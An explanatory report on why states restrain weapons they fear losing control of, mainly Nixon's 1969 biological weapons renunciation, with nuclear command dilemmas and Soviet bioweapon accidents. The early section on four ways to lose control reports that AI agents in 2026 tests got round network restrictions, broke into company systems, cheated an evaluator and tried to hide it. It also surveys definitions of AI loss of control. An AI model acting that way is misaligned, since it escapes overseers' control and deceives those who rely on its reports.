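# When states restrain technologies because they fear losing control of them themselves

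## What does it mean for a state to fear losing control of its own weapon?

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon, locked it away or narrowed its use because they doubted they could control it. US President Richard Nixon expressed this doubt when he renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said these weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and warned that they could cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations.

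This reason concerns the weapon's owner as much as its target. A germ that passes from person to person does not stop at a front line, so the state that releases it cannot choose who falls ill or for how long. In spoken remarks the same day, Nixon gave a different reason for limiting chemical weapons, whose use he called "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". He gave up germ weapons altogether but promised only not to be the first to use chemical weapons. One announcement is not enough to show that fear for oneself moves governments more than disgust does, and the phrase is ambiguous because an epidemic that nobody can control is also a humanitarian catastrophe.

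Unlike most military worries, this kind of fear is not relieved by more weapons. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote that deterrence is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". He expected the American military to lose control of some of what it creates, through accidents, sabotage and effects that nobody designed. He advised planning for failures, designing systems that recover from them, and helping opponents control their own systems, but he did not conclude that the military should stop creating new technologies. So a government that fears its own technology has at least two options, to hold back or to try to build better controls.

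### Four ways to lose control

In the sense that covers all these cases, a state loses control when its own weapon or system does something its leaders did not choose. This can happen in four ways.

- The effects spread back or last too long. Nixon's global epidemic is an example of such blowback, meaning harm to the side that uses or holds the weapon.
- Someone fires or steals the weapon without authority. In late 1960 a senior employee of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, feared this enough to advise a US soldier in West Germany to shoot at the nuclear bombs on German aircraft if he ever suspected misuse, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014).
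- Leaders rush into a wrong decision. Admiral James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that a president under intense time pressure might answer an attack that was not real with missiles that nobody can recall.
- The system itself acts against its operators' intentions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in tests at the company OpenAI got round network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

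The hurried decision fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the president in Winnefeld's example does choose to launch. But he bases that choice on a mistaken view of the situation, which more time might have corrected.

Only the last of these four kinds of loss is peculiar to AI. Epidemics, stolen bombs and false alarms were dangers long before it. Older machines fail by breaking, or by following their design in a situation the designers had not foreseen, whereas an AI agent can look for a way past the safeguard. In the OpenAI tests, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps. AI can also cause the older kinds of loss. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, worry that autonomous systems will make conflicts faster and so raise the risk of unintended escalation.

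For AI, "loss of control" has a narrower meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that have both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they have the opportunity. The report focuses on this active form and distinguishes it from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes both forms in one definition.

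These definitions are demanding, and experts disagree about whether anything will ever meet them. Some think human extinction is plausible; others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the relevant abilities as rudimentary and largely confined to laboratories. By September Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that three things had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also gives a looser definition that does not require the loss to be permanent: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain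 or stop an autonomous AI system.

Some research uses "loss of control" even more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically counts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that much of the existing work never explains what control is. The difference between mild and severe cases matters in practice to a government. Companies have already experienced mild, recoverable losses of control, but an irreversible loss is still a forecast. It could still motivate a state to act, because the global epidemic Nixon warned of was also a forecast.

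### Telling this fear from other motives

Several other motives can lead to the same decision. A government may want to spare the people the weapon would hit, or to save money. It may hope that renouncing a cheap and powerful weapon will keep rivals from acquiring one. Reputation also matters. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suspected that most governments would rather confine their strikes to military targets even where this brought no military advantage, because hardly anyone wants to be remembered for killing on an unprecedented scale (reprinted in Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*).

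Usually several of these are present at once. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary of a case study, traces the 1969 decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Even "fear" is too broad a word, since it can also mean fear of another state's weapons. Kritski and Almeida argue that governance often follows the perception of extreme risk, and they cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but neither example, as they describe it, involves a state afraid of its own arsenal. A public that dreads nuclear war mostly dreads the other side's missiles, and Kritski and Almeida attribute the 1972 treaty to pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations.

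Three questions help to tell the motives apart. What did decision-makers say in private, when they had no need to impress the public? Did the state keep weapons that were just as cruel but that it could control? Did the restraint end once control improved?

This report relies first on private papers because public statements are written for an audience. Nixon, for example, publicly presented his 1969 decisions on chemical and biological weapons as an initiative toward peace. The State Department's Office of the Historian, in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, lists declassified memoranda from that year, beginning with Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's request for an immediate review of the weapons programmes. These papers are also biased, since officials write memoranda to win arguments. Russian and Chinese archives are far less open, so the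 American record will always look richer than the rest.

Asking whether a state kept other cruel weapons helps expose weak humanitarian explanations. If a government destroys its biological weapons but keeps its napalm, compassion is probably not its only motive. But the answer doesn't show whether the government feared losing control of the weapon or judged it useless. These motives overlap heavily, because a general who cannot predict where a disease will spread has little use for it, whether or not he fears it.

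If a state held back from a weapon only because it could not control it, the state should return to the weapon once a reliable safeguard appears. If it stays away, something else is now restraining it, perhaps law or habit. Often nobody can test this, because no reliable safeguard ever appeared.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, gave a clear example of a weapon that leaders would refuse because they could not control it. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), he asked readers to imagine a device costing 10 billion dollars that could destroy the earth. It sits thousands of feet underground, wired to a computer and to thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets it off.

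Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does better than any rival on everything except controllability. Nothing could be more frightening. An enemy could hardly destroy it in time, and the system would include no human who might lose his nerve. The most simple-minded opponent could understand it, and it would probably cost little compared with existing military budgets. Kahn rated it less likely to go off by mistake than submarine missiles or bombers on airborne alert, because it had so few buttons, but he still thought the risk too high to accept.

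The Doomsday Machine fails on control, by which Kahn meant what happens if deterrence fails, not the chance of a misfire. The machine would then kill "too many people, and kill them too automatically", with no room for anyone to intervene or decide. Giving a person the trigger would not solve the problem, because no government would pay billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. Kahn judged that most decision-makers, if they had to choose, would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy the machine. They would also seriously consider less effective deterrents if a failure would kill fewer people.

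Kahn's evidence came from two years of briefings. Senior officers and civilian officials everywhere rejected the doomsday machine, and the few people drawn to it were mostly scientists and engineers. He also noticed that practical men spoke as if they would rather die by the other side's weapons than their own, which is the fear of one's own weapon in its simplest form. But the audiences were rejecting a caricature, and they gave up nothing by doing so. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) argues that Kahn invented it to ridicule the orthodox view of nuclear war as instant, automatic and unstoppable. Kahn did not think every state would refuse. Moral and political objections aside, his main explanation was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both satisfied powers with much to lose, and he could imagine a desperate or ambitious state buying such a machine.

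Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, as Kahn's former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls in a passage published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. In the film, a rogue American commander sends off a bomber without the president's authority, and its single bomb triggers a Soviet device that nobody can stop.

### Always and never

Real arsenals pose a milder version of Kahn's problem. According to *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' account of its film on weapons safety, American policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that would always work if called upon and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma.

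The two halves conflict. If a surprise attack kills the president, someone else must be able to fire to guarantee retaliation, but anyone who can fire without the president can also fire against his wishes. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, examine this problem in predelegation, the practice of authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Up to seven senior American commanders held such authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. To be able to act after losing all contact with Washington, each needed everything required for a legitimate launch order, so he could also make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. One set of instructions provided, under certain conditions, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president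 was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers wanted to change those instructions in 1968.

Measures on the "never" side can instead prevent authorized use. A coded lock that stops a rebellious officer also stops a loyal one who hasn't received the code. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control these weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones, which can worsen the conflict between the other two.

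Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write in *Pressing the Button* that each nuclear state has struck its own balance and shifted it over time. A common compromise requires two people to agree before any step that involves the weapons. The extreme "always" option is a "dead hand", a system that would launch missiles even if every political leader were dead. Lewis and Tertrais hold that the Soviet Union considered a system of that name but never put it into service, and that Russia's existing Perimetr system needs someone to switch it on and keeps a person in the decision. If they are right, even a state that badly wanted to guarantee retaliation did not fully automate it.

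Moving towards "never" therefore leaves a government less ready against its enemy. Kahn wanted nuclear powers to be so afraid of accidental war that they would accept "substantial degradations of capability" to avoid it. According to Wohlstetter's summary, he also reported that most of the people he asked, who were not running an arsenal in a crisis, preferred a force open to a clever attack but safe from accident over an invulnerable one with a one per cent risk of accidental war.

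### What restraint can consist of

Restraint is a state's decision not to develop, hold, deploy or use a technology it could have. The strongest form is renunciation, in which the state either never builds the weapon or destroys what it has built. A state may also confine itself to defensive research, as Nixon did when he limited work on germ weapons to vaccines and safety measures. It may keep a stockpile but promise not to use it first, as he did with chemical weapons. In weaker forms, the state keeps the weapon in service but moves it back from the front, puts a coded lock on it, or rules out some way of using it, such as launching on a warning before any warhead has landed.

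A government can do any of these alone or by agreement, but an agreement raises the problem of verifying that the other side keeps its word. In his 1969 statement, Nixon did both. He acted on germ weapons without waiting for other countries, then backed a British draft treaty to ban biological warfare and assured Americans that their intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

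Motive is easier to infer from the weaker forms of restraint. A government that destroys a weapon could be acting for almost any of the reasons above. A coded lock does not protect the people the bomb would be used against, save money or constrain rivals, so a government that pays for one is probably worried about losing control of the weapon.

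## Why did the United States give up biological weapons in 1969?

The United States had been working on germ weapons for 27 years when Nixon renounced them. By the late 1960s the Army stocked two lethal bacteria, which cause anthrax and tularemia, and three microbes meant mainly to incapacitate people, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. It also held two toxins, poisons that living organisms produce. The Army kept bomblets and spray tanks filled with these agents in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The list comes from *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker of Ed Regis's history of the programme.

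The stockpile was smaller than the list suggests. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a guide to the declassified papers, puts the anthrax due for destruction in 1970 at 220 pounds. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), told Nixon that the stocks came to pounds, not tons. The Pine Bluff factory mattered more than the stocks because it could start production within 30 days, whereas reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes containing Wheeler's remarks in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*.

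Few Americans paid attention to any of this until things went wrong. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, a site in Utah where the Army had been testing nerve gas in the open air. *The Ban on Biological Weapons*, a 1971 thesis by the Army major James Ramsden, gives the number as more than 6,000, while Tucker gives 3,000. The most notorious accident of the period therefore involved a chemical weapon, of the kind that Nixon went on to keep. Germs had also escaped, on a smaller scale. The thesis cites an Army count of 370 accidental infections at Fort Detrick, the main germ warfare laboratory, between 1943 and 1959, and 50 between 1960 and 1968. Because that record was improving and Nixon let defensive research with dangerous germs continue, laboratory accidents are unlikely to have led him to give up biological weapons.

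### The review

Defense Secretary Laird prompted the review for political reasons. According to Wampler's summary, his request of 30 April 1969 asked the National Security Council to study the chemical and biological programmes immediately because he expected criticism of them to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and on 28 May he issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). It ordered the departments to examine the foreign threat, the military usefulness of the weapons, their testing and storage, and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It was the first such review in over 15 years.

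The strongest technical case against germ weapons came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists that had finished its own study that summer. The advisers objected that the weapons act slowly and unreliably, and that the germs might mutate or settle in animals and keep infecting people long after a war. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept the panel's recommendations to renounce offensive germ warfare, stop all purchases for it and destroy the stocks. He also wanted the decision widely publicized, to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

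The armed forces maintained in their options paper for the review that biological weapons were reliable and controllable. By late October, though, the White House staff were conceding the point. Their notes for Kissinger, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, described the weapons' effectiveness and controllability as "admittedly questionable". The notes also offered the reassurance that, with its research and the existing factory in readiness, the country could quickly resume making offensive agents. That reassurance makes more sense for a weapon of doubtful use that one might still want back than for one thought too dangerous to own.

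Kissinger raised the question of control when officials met on 30 October. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, had suggested that a commander who wanted less destruction might prefer germs to nuclear weapons, for example in Western Europe. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied only that the population could be prepared. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, thought a good incapacitating chemical would be more useful than a germ because it works quickly and predictably and is not contagious. He added that there was little data on how well germ weapons would work even on an island, the Joint Chiefs' favourite scenario.

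The group sent its paper back for revision. According to the minutes at the Nixon Library (2019), it wanted the 11 issues regrouped under biological warfare, chemical warfare and the Geneva Protocol, which made it easier to give up one kind of weapon and keep the other. In the new version, dated 10 November, which Mauroni also reprints, the first of three arguments against lethal germ weapons was that "Control of the area of effect of known BW agents is uncertain." According to a footnote defending the weapons, the agents needed large safety zones, but tests had shown control to be possible "under other than a strategic attack". So even the weapons' defenders did not claim control over an attack on the largest scale.

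The other two arguments were that the United States did not need such weapons to deter a germ attack, and that keeping them reduced its options in arms control. None of the three concerned what the diseases do to people. The humane argument was made for keeping germs that incapacitate, on the grounds that they might let troops capture an area with less suffering than conventional weapons cause. When Kissinger summed up the choices for Nixon on 17 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured defensive research only.

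### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened the National Security Council's discussion by calling biological weapons a difficult and unpleasant subject that the Council knew little about. Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping the weapons, mainly as a deterrent. Without them, he said, the United States would have to answer a germ attack with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons, and so risk escalation. He added that the programme cost only 7 million dollars a year for agents and delivery systems, that no other country in the "free world" had one, and that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union was doing. The Joint Chiefs therefore wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the option to produce more.

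DuBridge doubted that germs could serve as a threat of retaliation at all. A disease might take two weeks to incubate, and the victim would then need another two weeks to strike back in kind. He also raised the problem of control. According to the minutes, he said, "We don't know how it spreads," and was unsure about possible epidemics. If the country needed a response short of nuclear war, he preferred chemical weapons.

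Laird agreed about biological weapons but was more worried about losing chemical weapons. He complained that the government had made a mistake by lumping the two together, since people who opposed one then opposed the other. He argued that chemical weapons were necessary for deterrence, while biological weapons were not, and that the country was "on the verge of losing our CW [chemical warfare] capability". He proposed renouncing biological warfare and continuing research on immunisation.

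Wheeler asked to keep the stockpile, but later in the same meeting he said that the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that it would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. The officials with most reason to value biological weapons gave them up without much of a struggle. This limits what the case can prove, because even a modest fear might have been enough to tip the decision.

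Nixon's remarks are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that he feared the weapon. In the minutes he talks about publicity, keeping tear gas, separating chemical from biological weapons, and moving some research to the health department, which "relaxes the scientists". He asks for a statement that shows "the right leadership" but has national security in mind. He does not mention epidemics or control. A week later, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents, he publicly gave the weapons' uncontrollable consequences as his reason for the decision. The minutes are only notes, and Kissinger's briefing paper for him had described the weapons' control and effectiveness as uncertain. But nothing in the minutes suggests that uncontrollable consequences were his main worry.

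The order that followed on 25 November was worded more carefully than the speech. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a secret document that the State Department has since published, allowed defensive research to include any study of offensive methods needed for defence. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and retaliate against them, and its stocks in West Germany could stay there. The renunciation did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The order's first item abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare", as Laird had wanted.

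### Did the weapons really threaten to escape control?

The earliest long study of the decision, written by Ramsden in 1971, treats problems of control as a major cause. Ramsden sorted the causes into public pressure, arms control aims and problems in using the weapons, and judged that the last was the overriding factor for Nixon and for a senior National Security Council official. But these "employment problems" included the weapons' unsuitability for retaliation as well as their unpredictable effects. Ramsden also had no access to the secret papers and got little from the National Security Council or the Defense Department, so he relied heavily on what the administration chose to say publicly.

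Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had known Kissinger for years, lobbied him against biological weapons. Interviewed at 94 for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalled giving Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to Nixon and later told Meselson that it had made a big impression on him. If so, the president had at least read a vivid story about a germ that nobody could contain. But this is a second-hand memory more than half a century old, so it is weak evidence.

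Tucker thinks the public rationale was false. In his Issues in Science and Technology review, he points to large secret field trials that he says had shown the agents to be fairly predictable under a wide range of conditions. In Operation Shady Grove in 1964, for example, a Skyhawk attack bomber released infectious bacteria over the Pacific on 20 nights. Five tugboats carrying caged rhesus monkeys were stationed in a line stretching up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it ceased to be infectious. Tucker adds that none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started the global epidemic Nixon warned about.

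The trials make it hard to believe that the weapons were useless. At the October meeting, Vannoy said germs would be highly effective against civilians, and another participant mentioned American experiments indicating that they would work extremely well in any air-conditioned building. But the generals lacked a good way to use them against soldiers in time to affect a battle.

Tucker's argument about control is weaker than it looks. The trials showed where a cloud goes on a steady ocean breeze and whether it infects a monkey, but not what happens afterwards, when infected people move about and animals pick up the germ. A disease can also outlast an attack without passing between people. Tularemia lives in rabbits and ticks, Q fever in sheep and cattle, and mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis between horses and people. The science advisers were worried about these animal reservoirs,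 and tests at sea could not resolve that worry. Tucker is right that Nixon's statement described a danger that the Army's existing stocks did not pose, but the renunciation also covered every germ that the United States might later have chosen, including contagious ones.

In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small secret stock of biological weapons in apparent violation of Nixon's order. It included smallpox, which is contagious, and 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler describes the stock as enough to sicken or kill millions of people. The president had lost control in a different sense, since officials kept weapons he had told the government to destroy. But nobody in 1969 seems to have foreseen this, so it cannot have been a motive.

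### The other motives

The argument that a nuclear power had little use for biological weapons appears in nearly every document. Kissinger asked on 30 October why anyone would need biological weapons if they were using nuclear ones. Mauroni, who works for the US Air Force, considers the argument popular but insufficient. He says the harder question is whether the United States would go straight to nuclear weapons if an enemy used biological weapons first, because it had nothing similar to respond with. Laird and DuBridge meant to keep chemical weapons as the middle option, which made it easier to give up biological weapons but harder to give up nerve gas.

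This motive is difficult to separate from doubts about control, since a weapon's usefulness depends partly on whether its owner can predict what it will do. A comparison with chemical weapons helps somewhat. Chemical agents had also escaped, as the sheep deaths in Utah showed, and officials worried about moving the weapons around the country. The military wanted to keep chemical weapons, so the Pentagon worked on safer binary versions, which carry two less dangerous chemicals that form a nerve agent only when they mix. It did not much want biological weapons, and the government gave them up. One reason for the difference is technical, as no casing can control a germ after its release. But the contrast also suggests that a government that fears a weapon could harm its own side will give it up more easily when few officials want to keep it.

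Another reason was the fear that other countries would copy the American program. Meselson traces his campaign against biological weapons to a visit to Fort Detrick in 1963, where a colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high and explained that it produced anthrax. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. Meselson immediately saw this as a reason to stop. The United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries could not, so it had an interest in keeping mass killing expensive. He told Statecraft that he thought this argument was irrefutable.

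Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer states that a "poor man's atomic bomb" was not worth having, although the secret trials had suggested that it was. The documents partly support this. Kissinger asked on 30 October whether countries could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But the options paper did not list the point among its arguments against a lethal capability, and most of the testimony for this motive was given after the fact. The motive is also a fear of what other states might do with their weapons, not of losing control of one's own. A government with that fear would want rivals to think the weapon was not worth having, whatever its own tests had shown.

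Public revulsion is easier to document. Ramsden describes how the accidents and the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam drew growing criticism in Congress and abroad through 1968 and 1969. According to the Office of the Historian, Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government had no settled position. On the eve of the decisive meeting, Laird told Kissinger that biological research could be supported but biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone".

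In a later, fuller study of the decision, on which the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary is based, Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan conclude that Nixon saw it as a military and political calculation, not a moral issue. The minutes of 18 November and Nixon's behaviour afterwards support this. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could never have achieved this because he lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders. Nixon added that it would give the liberals on his own staff something to think about. Wampler observes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

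There is a little evidence that moral concerns played a part. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether the United States would refrain on moral grounds from using germs first, even if it could conceal the attack. Nobody answered the moral question. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said instead that he could imagine circumstances for first use. A better objection to Tucker and Mahan is that a political calculation can have a moral cause. Nixon stood to gain from renouncing germ weapons only because other people found them abhorrent. Tucker argued in his 2000 review that a deep aversion to poison and disease helps explain why countries so rarely use them as weapons. This is consistent with what he and Mahan say about Nixon, because voters and foreign governments may feel a taboo that a president merely takes into account.

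The wish to protect chemical weapons explains the form of the decision better than any other motive, including the ban on the combined term, Laird's insistence on separating the two programmes, and the exceptions for tear gas and defoliants. When Vannoy asked in October whether the "humanitarian" use of tear gas might include saving American soldiers, Kissinger remarked that the word usually referred to the victim, and agreed with Spiers that such talk was hypocritical. North Vietnam called Nixon's announcement a cruel fraud because it left out tear gas and defoliants, but the *New York Times* reported that every major capital in Western Europe welcomed it.

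But protecting nerve gas cannot be the whole explanation either. It explains why Nixon wanted to give something up and why he would not give up chemical weapons, but not why everyone present saw biological weapons as the natural ones to give up. Doubts about whether they could be controlled were an important reason, along with their slow action and the lack of a target that nuclear or chemical weapons could not deal with.

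### The toxins

Nixon's statement did not address toxins, which come from living things but are not alive and cannot multiply in a victim. Botulinum toxin, for example, poisons the person who takes it in but does not spread to others. By December 1969 American stocks included 23,000 cartridges of it and a few hundred pounds of a staphylococcal toxin that makes people violently ill. If the United States renounced germ weapons because germs spread, it had no reason to renounce these toxins.

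Several of Nixon's advisers reasoned this way. DuBridge thought the ability to reproduce distinguished biological weapons from chemical ones, and that toxins were therefore chemical. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff agreed and advised judging toxins by their usefulness as chemical weapons. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a separate study of toxins. When officials discussed it on 29 January 1970, one pointed out that the disease toxins cause is not transmissible. McRae considered botulinum a poor military weapon because soldiers could be immunised against it and masks protected well. Vannoy replied that the military knew little about toxins and that they might turn out to be "the best thing we have".

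The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were made, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Laird wanted to allow only those that chemists could synthesise. Meselson recalls that Kissinger recommended Laird's compromise to Nixon. On 14 February 1970, Nixon announced that he was renouncing all toxins.

The White House said it was giving up toxins because a plant that makes them in quantity looks much like one that makes germs, so outsiders could not tell whether the United States was keeping its promise to give up germ weapons. This argument is sound for toxins made by bacteria, but it does not explain why Nixon also gave up synthetic toxins, which can be made without growing bacteria.

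Meselson has another explanation. He had written a paper on toxins for Kissinger, mostly about technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells, and had added a section on the president's authority and credibility. There he borrowed a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how a president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but the line was still effective. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only thing that had mattered to Nixon, and that nobody much cared about toxins. Meselson has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the rest of the record. DuBridge had warned in December that the world had to go on believing in the new policy. The United States also had little to lose, because it could not yet synthesise toxins and the Joint Chiefs thought only the staphylococcal one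 worth developing.

Fear of losing control therefore cannot explain the toxin decision, but concern for reputation and the wish for a simple rule can. That fear could still have mattered in November, when Nixon renounced germ weapons, because he gave up toxins largely to protect the credibility of that earlier decision. Once a government has publicly renounced one kind of weapon, it may have to give up others that it would not have feared on their own.

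### From renunciation to treaty

Britain presented a draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969, while the American review was under way. It prohibited the development, production, stockpiling and use of biological agents in all circumstances and required states to destroy their stocks. The draft was unpopular at first because, as Spiers told his colleagues, it separated biological from chemical weapons. According to Kissinger's notes, the United States would have to oppose the draft under any policy other than purely defensive research. Once Nixon renounced biological weapons, he could back it.

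The remaining issue was verification. The British text included no on-site inspections and relied on investigations under the United Nations after a complaint. Vannoy told the October meeting that without inspectors on the ground, the United States had "zero capability" of finding out whether another state could produce germ weapons. Kissinger doubted that even inspectors would get far without being intrusive, since nobody could tell from outside whether a plant was working on germ warfare, let alone whether the work was for attack or defence. He asked whether such inspections would bother the United States, and Spiers admitted there would be complications.

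William Cargo of the State Department said the verification problem would be "less acute" if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that, after limiting itself, the United States could argue for the treaty on the basis of what it would gain. If a country gives up its germ weapons in exchange for an unverified promise, the other side may cheat and be the only one armed. A country that has already destroyed its weapons faces that danger with or without a treaty, so it gains if others sign and keep their word and is no worse off in weapons if they cheat.

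Some officials objected that accepting an unverifiable ban on biological weapons would make it harder for Washington to resist unverifiable provisions in other agreements. Kissinger recommended supporting the British draft only in principle, subject to a satisfactory answer on verification. But once the United States had nothing left to trade, it had no leverage to insist on this condition. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation.

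The United States gave up its biological weapons but kept its chemical ones. The later Chemical Weapons Convention requires detailed inspections, and Meselson recalls that it allowed Russians to watch the Americans destroy their stocks. Chemical weapons plants are also easier to recognise, and the chemical industry helped design the inspection procedures because it wanted a better public image. But a state that still has weapons to give up also has a stronger reason to insist on checking what it gets in return.

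The convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Regis, whose book Tucker reviewed, therefore calls Nixon's decision naive. Tucker finds this too harsh, and argues that many more states would probably have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept treating them as legitimate. That is plausible but hard to test, because there is no way to know how many other states would have started programmes.

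Diplomats later tried to add inspections. Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, blames their failure on the American drug manufacturers' association, which assumed that its members would object to visits. He says he later asked Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, who said that the association had never consulted him and that he would have welcomed verification. The US government had other reasons too. Wampler notes that when it rejected a draft protocol in July 2001, it cited doubts that anyone could verify compliance, the protection of commercial secrets and the effect on its own defensive research. The concern about defensive research goes back to the 1969 exception, which allowed as much study of offensive methods as the defence might need.

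## Did the same fear restrain other states and other weapons?

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to expand their germ programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971, about the time Nixon decided to end the American programme. The Soviet papers are still secret, and Zilinskas relies mainly on interviews with former weapons scientists, who ranked well below the people who made the decision.

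The danger of an uncontrollable disease does not seem to have stopped the Soviet Union. Unlike the United States, it apparently filled weapons with the germs of plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* The same article puts the programme's staff at between 25,000 and 60,000 at its height. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military facilities, plus nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a pharmaceutical organisation.

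### Soviet accidents

The programme had been harming its own side since before the Second World War. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's germ institute, unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report his progress and infected two other people, and all three died. Kremlin officials concluded that the institute endangered the capital and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. In the early 1970s, wind carried smallpox virus from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea to a research ship. A scientist on board fell ill and, by Zilinskas's count, passed the disease to 11 people, five of whom died.

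The best-documented accident took place in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. People began dying of anthrax, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Thirteen years later, Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger against germ weapons, was able to investigate there. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so he and his colleagues worked from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

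Investigators mapped where 66 patients had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been within a strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday 2 April and rarely did again that month. Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area had started reserve training at the army base next to Compound 19 that Monday morning.

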